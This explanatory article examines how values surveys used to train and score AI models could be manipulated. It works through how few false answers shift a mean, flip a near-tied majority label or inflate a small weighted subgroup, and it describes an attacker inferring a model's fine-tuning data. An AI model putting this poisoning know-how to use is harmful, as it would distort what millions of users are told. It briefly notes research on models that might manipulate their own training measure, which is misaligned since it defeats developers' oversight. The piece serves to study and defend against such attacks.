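# Strategic manipulation of survey data used to set the values of AI systems

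## How does a survey become a target for an AI's values?

Strategic manipulation of survey data is the deliberate distortion of a survey's results to influence something that depends on them. Governments, companies and political movements have long had reasons to try it, since surveys inform laws, budgets and arguments about what the public wants. In the last few years, researchers have also used surveys to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with what people in different countries say they value. In some experiments, they train a model to answer as those people do.

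A *value target* is a measured distribution or average of people's stated values that developers train or prompt an AI system to match, or test it against. If such a target steered a chatbot that many millions of people consult about religion, family or politics, anyone who could shift the survey results could also shift, to some degree, what the chatbot tells those people. The possible size of that shift, and the difficulty of achieving it, depend on how researchers make the survey and how respondents' answers reach the model.

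### How researchers make a values survey

Most of the experiments take their answers from the World Values Survey. Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan started it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and it has since operated in more than 120 societies, by its own description. Researchers repeat it in rounds of fieldwork called *survey waves*. Wave 7 covers 2017 to 2022 and, together with the European study from the same years, reached more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*.

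The work starts with a questionnaire. For wave 7, the survey's central office supplied master versions in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and each national team had to provide a translation into every language spoken by at least 15% of its population. The office checked the translations before fieldwork, but some differences in meaning remained. For *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues asked native speakers to compare the national versions with the English one. The Vietnamese reviewer noticed that a statement about children suffering when a mother works for pay had become a statement about a mother who spends too much time working. The dataset therefore records the same number for an American and a Vietnamese respondent who agreed with different statements.

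The next step is to draw a sample. In wave 7, a country with more than two million people needed an effective sample of 1,200 adults, a smaller country 1,000, and a large and varied one such as China or Brazil at least 1,500. Interviews clustered in a few districts carry less information than the same number scattered at random, so a team that clusters has to interview more people to reach the same effective sample. A scientific committee approved each sampling plan before fieldwork began. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* describes a plan in which the polling firm Gallup Korea divides the country into eight regions and samples in two stages until it reaches 1,200 adults. According to the association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand*, the team there drew its sample from the electoral roll and sent the questionnaires by post. In most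 countries, interviewers talked to people face to face.

The national teams have considerable independence. In its call for researchers to join wave 8, the World Values Survey (2025) explains that each country's principal investigator raises the money for fieldwork, oversees data collection, may add up to 40 questions and sees the data before the public does. It welcomes companies, media and campaigning organisations as well as universities, and doesn't require the investigator to live in the country. The quality of the whole survey therefore depends on dozens of separately funded teams, though none of this implies wrongdoing.

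The next step after fieldwork is *weighting*, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population's known make-up. WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* lists 1,370 women and 928 men in Indonesia for wave 8. If women are half of Indonesian adults, an analyst can restore the balance by counting each woman as about 0.84 of a respondent and each man as about 1.24. The survey's central office then publishes the answers, with one row per anonymous respondent, and anyone can download them for free.

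### Random samples and volunteers

In a *probability sample*, researchers choose people at random from a list covering the population, such as New Zealand's electoral roll, so nobody can volunteer. Many online surveys instead use an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for a reward.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, measured how this difference affects accuracy. In the summer of 2021 it gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults, about 5,000 from each of three panels that recruit from randomly chosen addresses and each of three opt-in sources. It weighted all six samples the same way and compared them with 28 figures from government records and large official surveys. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8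 for the opt-in samples. Pew attributed much of the extra error to *bogus respondents*, people who answer falsely or carelessly, often to collect the reward. About 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels. The share was 19% among Hispanic adults in the opt-in samples.

Random selection does not remove every error. All three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, probably because politically engaged people are more willing to join a panel, and the opt-in samples did better on that one question. Pew also checked answers about facts, such as voting and work, against official figures. There is no official figure for how many people think children owe their parents obedience, so an error of six points in a values question could go unnoticed in a dataset for years.

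How easily someone can manipulate a survey depends mainly on whether the researchers choose the respondents or people can volunteer. In a country of 40 million adults, a random sample of 1,200 reaches about one person in 33,000. Someone who wants to skew the results will almost certainly never be invited to take part, but they can join an opt-in panel the same day.

### From one answer to a model

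An interviewer in Jordan might read out the statement that men on the whole make better political leaders than women do, and a respondent might strongly agree. This answer could affect an AI system in four ways.

A survey could become fine-tuning data, the examples developers use to train an existing model further. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) chose 50 World Values Survey questions and reduced each culture's answers to a single label per question. For "Arabic culture" they averaged the answers from Jordan and Iraq. The resulting label for a statement about political leaders was "strongly agree", while the label for the United States was "disagree". Fifty examples are too few to train on, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4 reword the questions, discarded rewordings that changed the meaning, and swapped in synonyms to get more variants.

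In their notation, a training example is a pair (*x*, *y*ᵈ), where *x* is a question and *y*ᵈ is the label for culture *d*. The rewording replaces *x* with a new question *x*′ and keeps *y*ᵈ. Training then adjusts the model *f* to minimize the average loss ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*ᵈ), which measures how far its answers are from the labels, over the old and new pairs. With five templates per question and two variants per template, 50 questions yield 500 additional examples. These examples reuse the original labels and add no new opinions, so if *y*ᵈ is wrong, all ten new examples for that question repeat the error.

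Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service cost about six dollars. Li and colleagues then tested the resulting model mainly on tasks the survey did not cover, such as detecting hate speech and offensive language in nine languages, where it scored 8.1% better on average than plain GPT-3.5. This matters for manipulation because answers to a few dozen questions about values changed how the model judged quite different material.

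Survey answers can also stand in for preference data. Developers normally collect preference data by showing people several replies to the same request and asking which they like best; training then makes the favoured sort of reply more likely. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, used World Values Survey answers in place of such rankings. They took 94 questions, reworded each one 20 times, and trained two small open models to pick the "right" option. The right option for question *i* is

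*y*ᵢ = aggr(*r*ᵢ₁, …, *r*ᵢₘ),

where *r*ᵢ₁ to *r*ᵢₘ are the answers of *m* participants and "aggr" is the mean, the median or the most common answer.

That choice can decide what the model learns. In an invented example using the statement about political leaders, 300 out of 1,000 people strongly agree, 180 agree, 270 disagree and 250 strongly disagree. If the options are numbered from 1 to 4 in that order, the mean is 2.47, which rounds to "agree", while the median is "disagree" and the most common answer is "strongly agree". A few false answers could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on which rule the developer picked.

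Qi and colleagues wanted a way to protect respondents' privacy. To show the risk, they fine-tuned a model on regional averages, then acted as an attacker inspecting the finished model to work out which region a given set of answers came from. The attack succeeded with high probability, which shows that an outsider can detect the survey's effect on the model.

Country-conditioned prompts require no training. The developer names a country in the instructions and hopes the replies move towards what people there say. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tried this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B with 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. They asked each question in four ways: in the local language with no mention of a country; with a note that the user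 comes from a particular country, such as Jordan; with an instruction to answer as a Jordanian; and with a request to predict how a Jordanian would answer.

They scored the replies by distance. Let *H* be the weighted distribution of human answers, *B* the model's reply to the plain English question and *R* its reply under the prompt. Then

directional alignment = *d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*),

where *d* runs from 0 to 1 and, for ordered options, measures how far along the scale one would have to move the model's answer to match the human ones. Suppose that 50% of Jordanians strongly agree with the statement, 30% agree, 15% disagree and 5% strongly disagree (again invented figures). A model that says "disagree" stands at a distance of 0.45. If the prompt moves it to "agree", the distance falls to 0.25 and the prompt earns a score of 0.20.

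The actual gains were smaller. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict a national's answer cut the average distance from 0.343 to 0.270, while mentioning the user's country cut it by only 0.007. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results hardly differed across the three prompts that named a country. Our Jordanian respondent's answer is part of *H*, the standard of comparison, and never enters any of these models. It has influence only if a developer then adopts whichever wording scores best. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a high score is desirable.

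Developers use benchmark scores to compare models and decide what to improve, so scoring models against the survey gives it the same indirect sort of power. Kazemi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on 94 questions in 21 pairings of country and language, and counted a reply as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least 50% of that average. In their example, the survey average is 8 out of 10 and the model's answer is 4, which counts as an error. If the survey average had been 7, the gap would have been 43% and the same answer would have passed.

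Some researchers use the survey both to train models and to score them. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small open models on wave 7 answers and scored them on the answers of other wave 7 respondents from 14 countries. All six scored higher after fine-tuning, but their replies also became much more uniform. On a measure of how far replies differ between cultural groups, real people score 37.9, while every model scored at least 17.5 before fine-tuning and below 11 after it. On a question about attending religious services, the fine-tuned models' replies concentrated on the option that 39% of people had chosen. If other training methods have the same effect, then which answer is most common matters most, and a manipulator would do best to target questions where the top two answers are nearly tied.

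### Prototypes and products

All of these studies are research prototypes or tests. Li and colleagues altered their own copy of GPT-3.5, not the public version, and Wedgwood's and Kazemi's groups questioned commercial models without changing them. The catalogue entry for the World Values Survey's wave 7 data lists "No commercial usage" among its terms, which may be one reason for companies to gather their own answers, as two have done.

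In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the participants were roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, and used an online platform called Polis to vote on proposed rules or add their own. Anthropic turned the result into a "constitution", a list of written principles, and trained a new model to follow it. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues write in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that, to their knowledge, this was the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced public input. It was an experiment with a separate model, so it shows that developers can use public votes to train a model, but not that such votes govern a product.

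OpenAI's exercise came closer to being a target. The company publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A model also ranked the replies according to the Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In August 2025 the company announced that the adopted changes would go into the next release of the Spec.

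People at OpenAI read the proposals from this exercise and could refuse them, an obstacle that a manipulator would not face with CultureLLM, where labels go straight into training. But the exercise had only 1,000 recruits, all of whom had to read English, and OpenAI acknowledged that its entry criteria biased the selection. Neither company used a probability sample of the world's population, and neither exercise was a recurring survey with a known date for the next round.

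### Why a fixed target goes stale

The World Values Survey aims to run a new wave every five years, but the waves have come irregularly. The European University Institute lists wave 1 as 1981 to 1984 and wave 2 as 1990 to 1994; wave 6 ended in 2014 and wave 7 began in 2017. Each country normally gets one survey per wave. Wedgwood and colleagues used wave 7, the latest available, to test the models of 2026, so the human answers were up to nine years old.

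How much a survey's age matters depends on the question. Religious belief usually shifts slowly across a population, while political views can change within a year or two. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis reports that the 2025 survey in Greece found more interest in politics than the previous wave. A model trained on the older Greek answers would still reproduce the earlier attitudes, and it would pass a benchmark that used the same data.

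The obvious remedy is a *time-indexed target*, which carries a date and which developers replace or adjust when new data arrive. If *V*(*c*, *q*, *t*) is the distribution of answers in country *c* to question *q* at time *t*, a fixed target keeps *t* at, say, 2018, while a time-indexed target moves to the latest *t* with data. Developers would retrain the model, revise its prompts or rescore it after every wave. Between waves, they might estimate the current *V* from faster sources such as online searches, a technique called nowcasting. New data will come from wave 8 of the World Values Survey, which launched in January 2024 and is planned to cover more than 80 countries, and from the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, whose fieldwork began in December 2025. However, none of the projects above updates its target on a schedule, and the time-indexed target remains a proposal for now.

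When the wave 7 interviews took place, hardly anyone could have expected them to be used to train a chatbot, so nobody had much reason to distort them for that purpose. The next wave loses this advantage once developers promise to follow it, because everyone with an interest in the outcome then knows in advance which survey to influence and roughly when. They also get another chance a few years later.

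### What counts as manipulation

A survey result can be wrong without any manipulation. Sampling error comes from chance differences in who enters the sample. If 1,200 people are drawn at random from an evenly split population, the result will usually be within about 2.8 percentage points of the true figure, and a larger sample narrows that range. Careless respondents aren't trying to change the result either, only to finish quickly or collect a reward, but their answers can still lean in one direction, as those of Pew's habitual yes-sayers did.

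Sincere mobilisation is harder to classify. A church or trade union may urge its members to answer any survey that reaches them, and they may all answer truthfully. In a probability sample, this could even improve the survey by bringing in people who would otherwise have refused. In an opt-in survey, the same appeal can fill the sample with one group and make its views look far more common than they are.

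*Strategic manipulation* is a deliberate attempt to make a survey's result differ from what a sound sample of truthful people would have shown, in order to affect what follows from that result. Under this definition, the mobilisers manipulate a survey when they set out to make their group look larger than it is, or tell people what to answer. Researchers can seldom identify manipulation from a dataset alone, because it depends on intention, and a false answer from someone who wanted a gift card looks the same as one from someone who wanted to change an AI. Much of what researchers know about false survey data concerns people who wanted rewards such as gift cards. This research shows what a determined group could get past a survey's defences, but provides much less evidence about whether any group has tried.

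There are four main ways to manipulate data on people's values. In an organised response campaign, a movement, company or party gets many real people to take a survey or coaches them on their answers. Bots and paid impostors fill in questionnaires while posing as the people the researchers wanted to reach. A state that controls surveys can remove questions, decide who may do the fieldwork, or make people afraid to answer honestly. If developers estimate values from online traces, anyone who can produce searches, posts or likes in bulk can distort the estimate.

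## What do Campbell's and Goodhart's laws predict for such a target?

These four routes all take effort, and nobody will make that effort unless something worth having depends on the survey. Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, two rules of thumb from the 1970s, describe what happens to a measurement once people base decisions on it.

### Campbell's two claims

The American psychologist Donald Campbell studied how to tell whether government programmes work. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell called these two laws, but they are now known together as Campbell's law.

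Campbell found both effects in police work. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by leaving a complaint unrecorded until they had solved the crime, which made the figure wrong. They could also raise it by getting a burglar to confess to other unsolved burglaries. Drawing on work by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell reported that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence the more burglaries he admitted to. Skolnick believed many of these confessions were false, so the pressure to raise the rate had damaged criminal justice as well as the statistics.

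In a values survey, the published answers are the indicator. They become corrupt if, for example, the share of Jordanians recorded as preferring male political leaders no longer matches what Jordanians think. The social process behind the indicator is the way people form and express their values. That process would suffer if party officials coached people on what to answer, or if people who disliked the coaching began refusing interviews. People might also adopt the values that a chatbot presents as their country's own. The next survey wave would then record their new opinions accurately, but the chatbot would have partly shaped them. Campbell gave no example of a survey having such effects, so this is an inference from his law.

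Campbell thought American respondents would soon know the purpose of an opinion survey before answering it, and would have the right to use the results for their own political purposes. He predicted that if a city used surveys to judge its local services, political organisations would campaign for particular answers and some people would attempt the equivalent of stuffing ballot boxes. He still thought surveys could be useful with suitable safeguards. He had no cases to support this forecast, and he described even the evidence for his laws as mostly anecdotal.

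### Goodhart's law and the popular version

Goodhart's law came from the British economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation looked for a target they could influence more directly. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns affected the measures that the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control something. He calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" in his own account, which Central Bank Online reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

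Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine relationships that depend heavily on the institutions of the time. For a values survey, the relationship is between what people tell an interviewer and what they value. Researchers have mostly observed this relationship when the answers had few consequences.

Goodhart's law fits survey targets imperfectly. A central bank tries to push the money supply up or down, while a developer who trains a model on survey answers only wants the model to copy them. The law applies more directly to a benchmark score, which developers try to raise. Campbell's law is a better guide to the survey answers, because it covers outsiders who care about the resulting decision.

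Most people know a later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on the auditing of British universities. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree, but Strathern's sentence says that the measure fails whenever it becomes a target. A developer who took that literally would never use a survey as a target. Under Campbell's version, the developer could still ask how much pressure a particular use creates.

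### Four ways a target can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that pursuing a measure can break its relationship with the goal behind it. They call whoever uses the measure the regulator, which here is the AI developer.

*Regressional* failure comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a developer wants a model to reflect what is distinctive about Jordan, and picks the questions on which Jordanian answers differ most from the world average. The measured difference is

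*M* = *G* + *ε*,

where *G* is the true difference and *ε* is sampling error. By choosing large values of *M*, the developer also tends to choose large values of *ε*. Say that both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points for *G* and 3 for *ε*. The best estimate of *G* is then 36/(36 + 9) = 0.8 times *M*, so a measured gap of 15 points probably reflects a real gap of about 12. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems in building AI agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest kind of failure to beat, because a statistician can make just this sort of correction.

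*Extremal* failure occurs when someone optimizes a measure so hard that it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. Among ordinary models, a higher score against the survey may go with a more accurate picture of how people in a country think. A developer who trains hard for the score alone may get a model that always gives the most common answer. The models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned moved in this direction, as their scores rose while their replies for different cultures became more alike.

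In *causal* failure, the developer's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, chatbots might match survey answers best in countries whose languages are common online, and users in those countries might also be the most satisfied. The abundance of text could explain both. If a developer fine-tuned a model on survey answers from Mongolia, the match would improve, but Mongolian users might be no more satisfied.

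*Adversarial* failure requires somebody else, with a different aim, who acts because the developer relies on the measure. Suppose a developer can choose among several online surveys of one country and trusts the one with the most responses. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the developer's measure is

*M*ᵣ = *G*ᵣ + *X*.

Here *G*ᵣ is the survey's real quality, *M*ᵣ is the response count that the developer uses to judge it, and *X* is whatever raises the count without improving the survey. A movement wants the developer to adopt answers that lean its way. If *G*ₐ is the size of that lean, the movement tries to make

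*M*ₐ = *G*ₐ × *X*

as large as possible. In practice, it sends its members to one survey, so that the extra responses and the slanted answers arrive together. The developer, looking for the highest count, is then likely to choose the very survey that the movement has filled.

Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category, which is the one that matters most for strategic manipulation. The other kinds of failure can occur without anyone wanting to mislead the developer, and a good correction for them generally keeps working, but an adversary can respond to a correction. For example, if the developer switched to the survey with the best balance of ages, the movement could recruit members of the ages it lacked.

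The same category includes "cobra effects", named after a story about colonial India. British officials supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, when researchers pay for completed questionnaires in opt-in panels, bogus respondents fill them out for the reward, whatever the survey is for. A movement, by contrast, has reason to manipulate a survey only if the result matters.

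In AI research, the adversary is usually the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments on training models against an imperfect automated judge, and uses "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates the measure. The experimenters considered their models too weak to do this but warned that later ones might. When the target comes from a survey, the adversaries are people and organisations, who can manipulate the data before training begins.

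### When is a survey worth manipulating?

Campbell observed that people in the Chicago region distrusted the vote count and trusted the census, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote and only a few weak ones protected the census. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had until recently made little use of the census. Good precautions could not fully offset high stakes, and an easily falsified figure could stay accurate as long as nobody had a reason to falsify it.

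His other examples bring in cost and knowledge. Police could hide complaints cheaply because nobody kept an independent record of them. In his forecast about surveys, the campaigns begin once respondents know how officials will use the results. Campbell wrote no formula, but a simple one captures the reasoning. Someone has a motive to manipulate a survey when

*p* × *B* > *C*,

where *B* is how much they would value the change they want in the AI, *p* is the chance that altering the answers brings it about, and *C* is the cost of altering them, including the risk of exposure. High stakes raise *B*, a known link between answers and outcomes raises *p*, and answers that are cheap to change lower *C*. The scores below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these quantities for values surveys.

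| Condition | Values surveys today | The same surveys steering a widely used AI |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Low to moderate | High |
| Known link from answer to outcome | Weak | Strong if the developer publishes its method and dates |
| Answers cheap to change | No for outsiders facing a probability sample; yes in an opt-in panel | The same |

An embarrassing survey result can already annoy a government, but it doesn't automatically change any law or product. A survey that steered a popular chatbot could affect millions of conversations, and interested groups could read in advance how the developer turned answers into training data. With a time-indexed target, they would also know when to act. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, published by the social research foundation ISRF, describes Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's findings on English hospitals facing a four-hour limit on emergency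 waits. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations for the period in which officials measured their performance. A campaign to manipulate a survey wave would similarly need to last only as long as the fieldwork.

A developer could keep its method secret to lower *p*. But then the public couldn't check where the AI's values came from, and the secret might not last. Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to a model could work out which region's answers it had been fine-tuned on.

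How hard it is to change answers depends on how researchers conduct the survey, not on how the results are used, so the last row of the table stays the same. A government that controls fieldwork can bypass random selection, but most other groups cannot.

### The Doing Business index

The closest precedent is the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Bank staff collected much of the information through questionnaires filled out by lawyers, accountants and other local experts. Governments cared about their rank, and many complained when it fell.

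In August 2020, the World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) disclosed reports of irregular changes to the data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. That December, the World Bank (2020) published corrections for the four countries affected: China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. It then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how the changes happened. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

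In October 2017, the draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2018 report ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Chinese officials had been complaining about the ranking for months, while the bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. Investigators found that aides to the bank's president pressed the team to look for ways to improve China's position. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but the bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons. Using only the better results from Beijing and Shanghai would have raised other countries too. A small group then changed three figures, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, choosing points where they could defend a different judgement. China's score rose by nearly one point, which was enough to return it to 78th because the countries'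 scores were so close together. A values target is fragile in the same way when survey answers are nearly tied, because a small change in the data can alter their order.

The draft list of most improved countries for the 2020 edition had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. According to the investigators, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was then a director at the bank, told the team to move Jordan down. A check found that Jordan's figures were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's instead. Machen and colleagues concluded that the changes were probably made to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the bank, including its large contracts for paid advice.

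The Azerbaijan episode comes closest to the manipulation of survey answers. Djankov suspected that the government had improperly influenced the people who supplied the information. The team's check confirmed most of the reforms it had credited, but it left out three on his instructions. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points and its place on the list of most improved countries. Djankov defended the decision as correct. The episode complicates the design of safeguards, because an official allowed to discard suspicious answers can also use that power to lower a score.

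Georgieva rejected the account of her role, saying "I disagree fundamentally with the findings" (Devex, *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*). Djankov denied revising the 2018 edition. The investigators did not allege misconduct by government officials and described the officials' interest in their rankings as often legitimate. The World Bank (2021) announced on 16 September 2021 that it would discontinue the report.

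The case is also relevant to Campbell's second claim. After the 2018 edition, the bank's leaders worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects meant to improve China's results. These projects gave both sides a reason to favour reforms that the index counted, even if Chinese companies needed other reforms more.

The Doing Business case provides little evidence about whether outsiders could corrupt survey answers, because the changes were made inside the bank after the experts had answered. Every government also has an obvious direction to push a ranking, but may not care about most questions in a values survey. The parallel is stronger for the AI developer. A company that needs a government's permission to operate could be tempted to adjust that country's target, much as the bank's staff adjusted the figures of an important member. Outsiders could catch this if they had the original answers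 and the developer's method. Machen and colleagues suggested opening the Doing Business data to outside researchers, and the World Values Survey already publishes its respondents' answers.

### Objections to the laws

Both laws now have mathematical versions, though the originals can fairly be called adages, since Goodhart was half joking and Campbell relied on anecdotes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often that gap is very large. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. The strong version is more likely when the tails are long, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible.

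Chance errors in a random survey have short tails, so with 1,200 respondents an error of ten percentage points almost never happens. A campaign might cause an error that large in one wave of an opt-in survey after years without trouble, so a good record would be little reassurance. However, the theorem concerns what happens as someone optimises a measure further and further, and a survey percentage can't exceed 100. The theorem is useful for identifying dangerous errors but not for predicting how often they will occur.

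Some indicators stay useful while people base decisions on them. Campbell described the American census and cost-of-living index as "relatively immune to distortion", and wanted researchers to study how such institutions worked. The cost-of-living index probably resists distortion because government staff collect prices from so many sellers that no single seller matters much. A random sample with independent interviewers is protected in a similar way. Campbell's examples count heavily against the popular version of Goodhart's law, but they are compatible with Campbell's law, since an institution can withstand pressure to distort its data.

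The most serious objection is that a single respondent has very little influence. One person in a random sample of 1,200 can change the share who agree with a statement by about 0.08 percentage points. Even if a developer copied the survey results exactly, no user would notice the difference. Averaging the answers can give people with strong views a reason to exaggerate, but each person's influence is still tiny, and most people probably prefer to say what they think.

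This is a good reason not to expect widespread lying by people acting alone, but it does not apply to an organisation that controls many answers. An organisation that could replace 120 of the 1,200 answers with its own could move the result by up to ten points, and a company or ministry that ran the fieldwork would have access to all of them. Members of a movement also do not have to believe that their own answers will be decisive, just as millions of people vote in national elections although a single ballot almost never changes the result.

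## How many false answers does it take to move a target?

Whether a survey is worth manipulating depends partly on how many false answers the job requires. For an average, this is easy to calculate. Let *m* be the average of the genuine answers, *a* the average of the false ones, and *e* the *contamination rate*, the share of all answers that are false. The survey's average becomes (1 − *e*)*m* + *ea*, so the false answers have moved it by

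*e*(*a* − *m*).

Suppose 1,200 genuine answers on a scale from 1 to 10 average 4.0, and a manipulator adds 60 false answers of 10. The contamination rate is 60/1,260, or 4.8%, and the false answers lie six points above the genuine average, so the average rises by 0.29 to 4.29. If the genuine answers have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error, or typical chance error in the average, is 3/√1,200 = 0.087. The shift is 3.3 times the standard error. An analyst comparing this wave with an uncontaminated earlier one would probably conclude that opinion had changed.

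A standard deviation of 3 is realistic. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three open models with World Values Survey answers on how important God is in people's lives, also on a scale from 1 to 10. Among about 1,200 Slovaks, the average was 6.4 and the standard deviation about 3.3, so adding 60 false answers of 10 would raise the average by 0.17, or 1.8 standard errors. The Chinese sample had about 3,000 people, but its average was lower, at 2.8, and its answers varied less. Adding 60 false answers of 10 to that sample would raise the average by 0.14, or about 3.1 standard errors.

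The direction of the false answers matters as much as their number. If 60 careless people picked answers at random, their answers would average 5.5 and move the result in the first example by only 0.07. A manipulator would need 110 false answers of 10 to raise that result by half a point, and 240 to raise it by one point.

A larger sample doesn't protect against manipulation if the share of false answers stays the same. With 12,000 genuine answers and 600 false tens, the average still rises by 0.29, but the standard error falls to 0.027, so the wrong average looks more precise. A manipulator does, however, need more false answers to shift the average of a larger sample by the same amount.

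### Near-ties and small groups

Far fewer false answers are enough when a developer reduces a question to one label. Suppose the label is whatever the majority thinks, and 594 people agree with a statement while 606 disagree. Adding 13 false answers makes the count 607 to 606 and changes the label from "disagree" to "agree". The share who agree rises by only half a percentage point, but the model learns the opposite opinion. Someone who could alter existing answers would need to change only seven. The political scientist Sean Westwood's estimate of how few fake respondents could flip an election poll also depends on the results being close.

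Thirteen false answers would be almost impossible to detect in such a result. If 49.5% of the population agree, a random sample of 1,200 would show a majority agreeing more than a third of the time, even without any manipulation. A developer could remove most of the danger by recording the question as evenly split.

Small groups are vulnerable even when the result isn't close. If 6 people out of 100 agree with a statement, 12 false answers bring the total to 18 out of 112, or 16%, so support appears to have nearly tripled. A British survey that reported a surge in churchgoing among young adults had this weakness, because the group was small and the starting figure was low.

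Weighting can enlarge the error in the national result. Suppose the group makes up 100 of the 1,200 people in the sample but 20% of the population, so each member counts as more than two people. If 30% of the whole sample agree, the 12 false answers would raise the unweighted national figure by 0.7 points. After weighting, the group accounts for a fifth of the national figure, so a ten-point rise within the group adds two points nationally. A manipulator can therefore get almost three times the effect by claiming to belong to a group that researchers struggle to reach.

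Some experiments use groups much smaller than 100. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided respondents by country, sex, age and education, and kept the 63 groups with at least ten people. If ten answers average 4.0, adding two false answers of 10 raises the average to 5.0. For each of two models, they picked the five groups it represented worst and fine-tuned it on those groups' answers to other questions. This took fewer than 1,200 training examples and reduced the measured bias of Bielik, a Polish model, by 16.8%. Afterwards, the groups Bielik represented worst were elderly Chinese people instead of Americans. False answers from one small group could also change how a model represents people in another country.

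Czolgowski and Iyasele repeatedly resampled each group's answers to get a range for its distance from the model, and chose groups by the lower end of that range. This kept them from selecting a small group because of a few odd answers that occurred by chance. Resampling would not expose a coordinated set of false answers, because it treats every answer as genuine. False answers that agree with one another can even narrow the range.

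### Which target is hardest to move?

The same 60 answers have different effects on different targets. Suppose the 1,200 genuine answers consist of 390 1s, 120 2s, 130 3s, 90 4s, 120 5s, 80 6s, 60 7s, 60 8s, 60 9s and 90 10s. Their average is 4.0 and their standard deviation is 3, as in the first example.

| Target | Genuine answers only | With 60 false tens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.29 |
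| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom 10% | 3.66 | 3.98 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Share answering 6 or more | 29.2% | 32.5% |
| Share answering 10 | 7.5% | 11.9% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The middle of 1,260 answers is about the 630th. All the false answers are at the top, so this is also the 630th of the 1,200 genuine answers. The manipulator moves the target only from the 50th percentile of genuine opinion to the 52.5th, and in this example people at both points answered 3. More generally, the target moves to the genuine percentile 50/(1 − *e*), so a manipulator can't place the median wherever they like until about half of all answers are false.

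But a median moves in jumps. Here, 81 false tens would raise it from 3 to 4, while the mean would rise by only 0.38. The difference between the two shifts can be larger when people are divided. In the earlier invented example about political leaders, where 480 of 1,000 people agree or strongly agree, 41 false answers of "strongly agree" change the median from "disagree" to "agree" and move the mean by 0.06 on the four-point scale.

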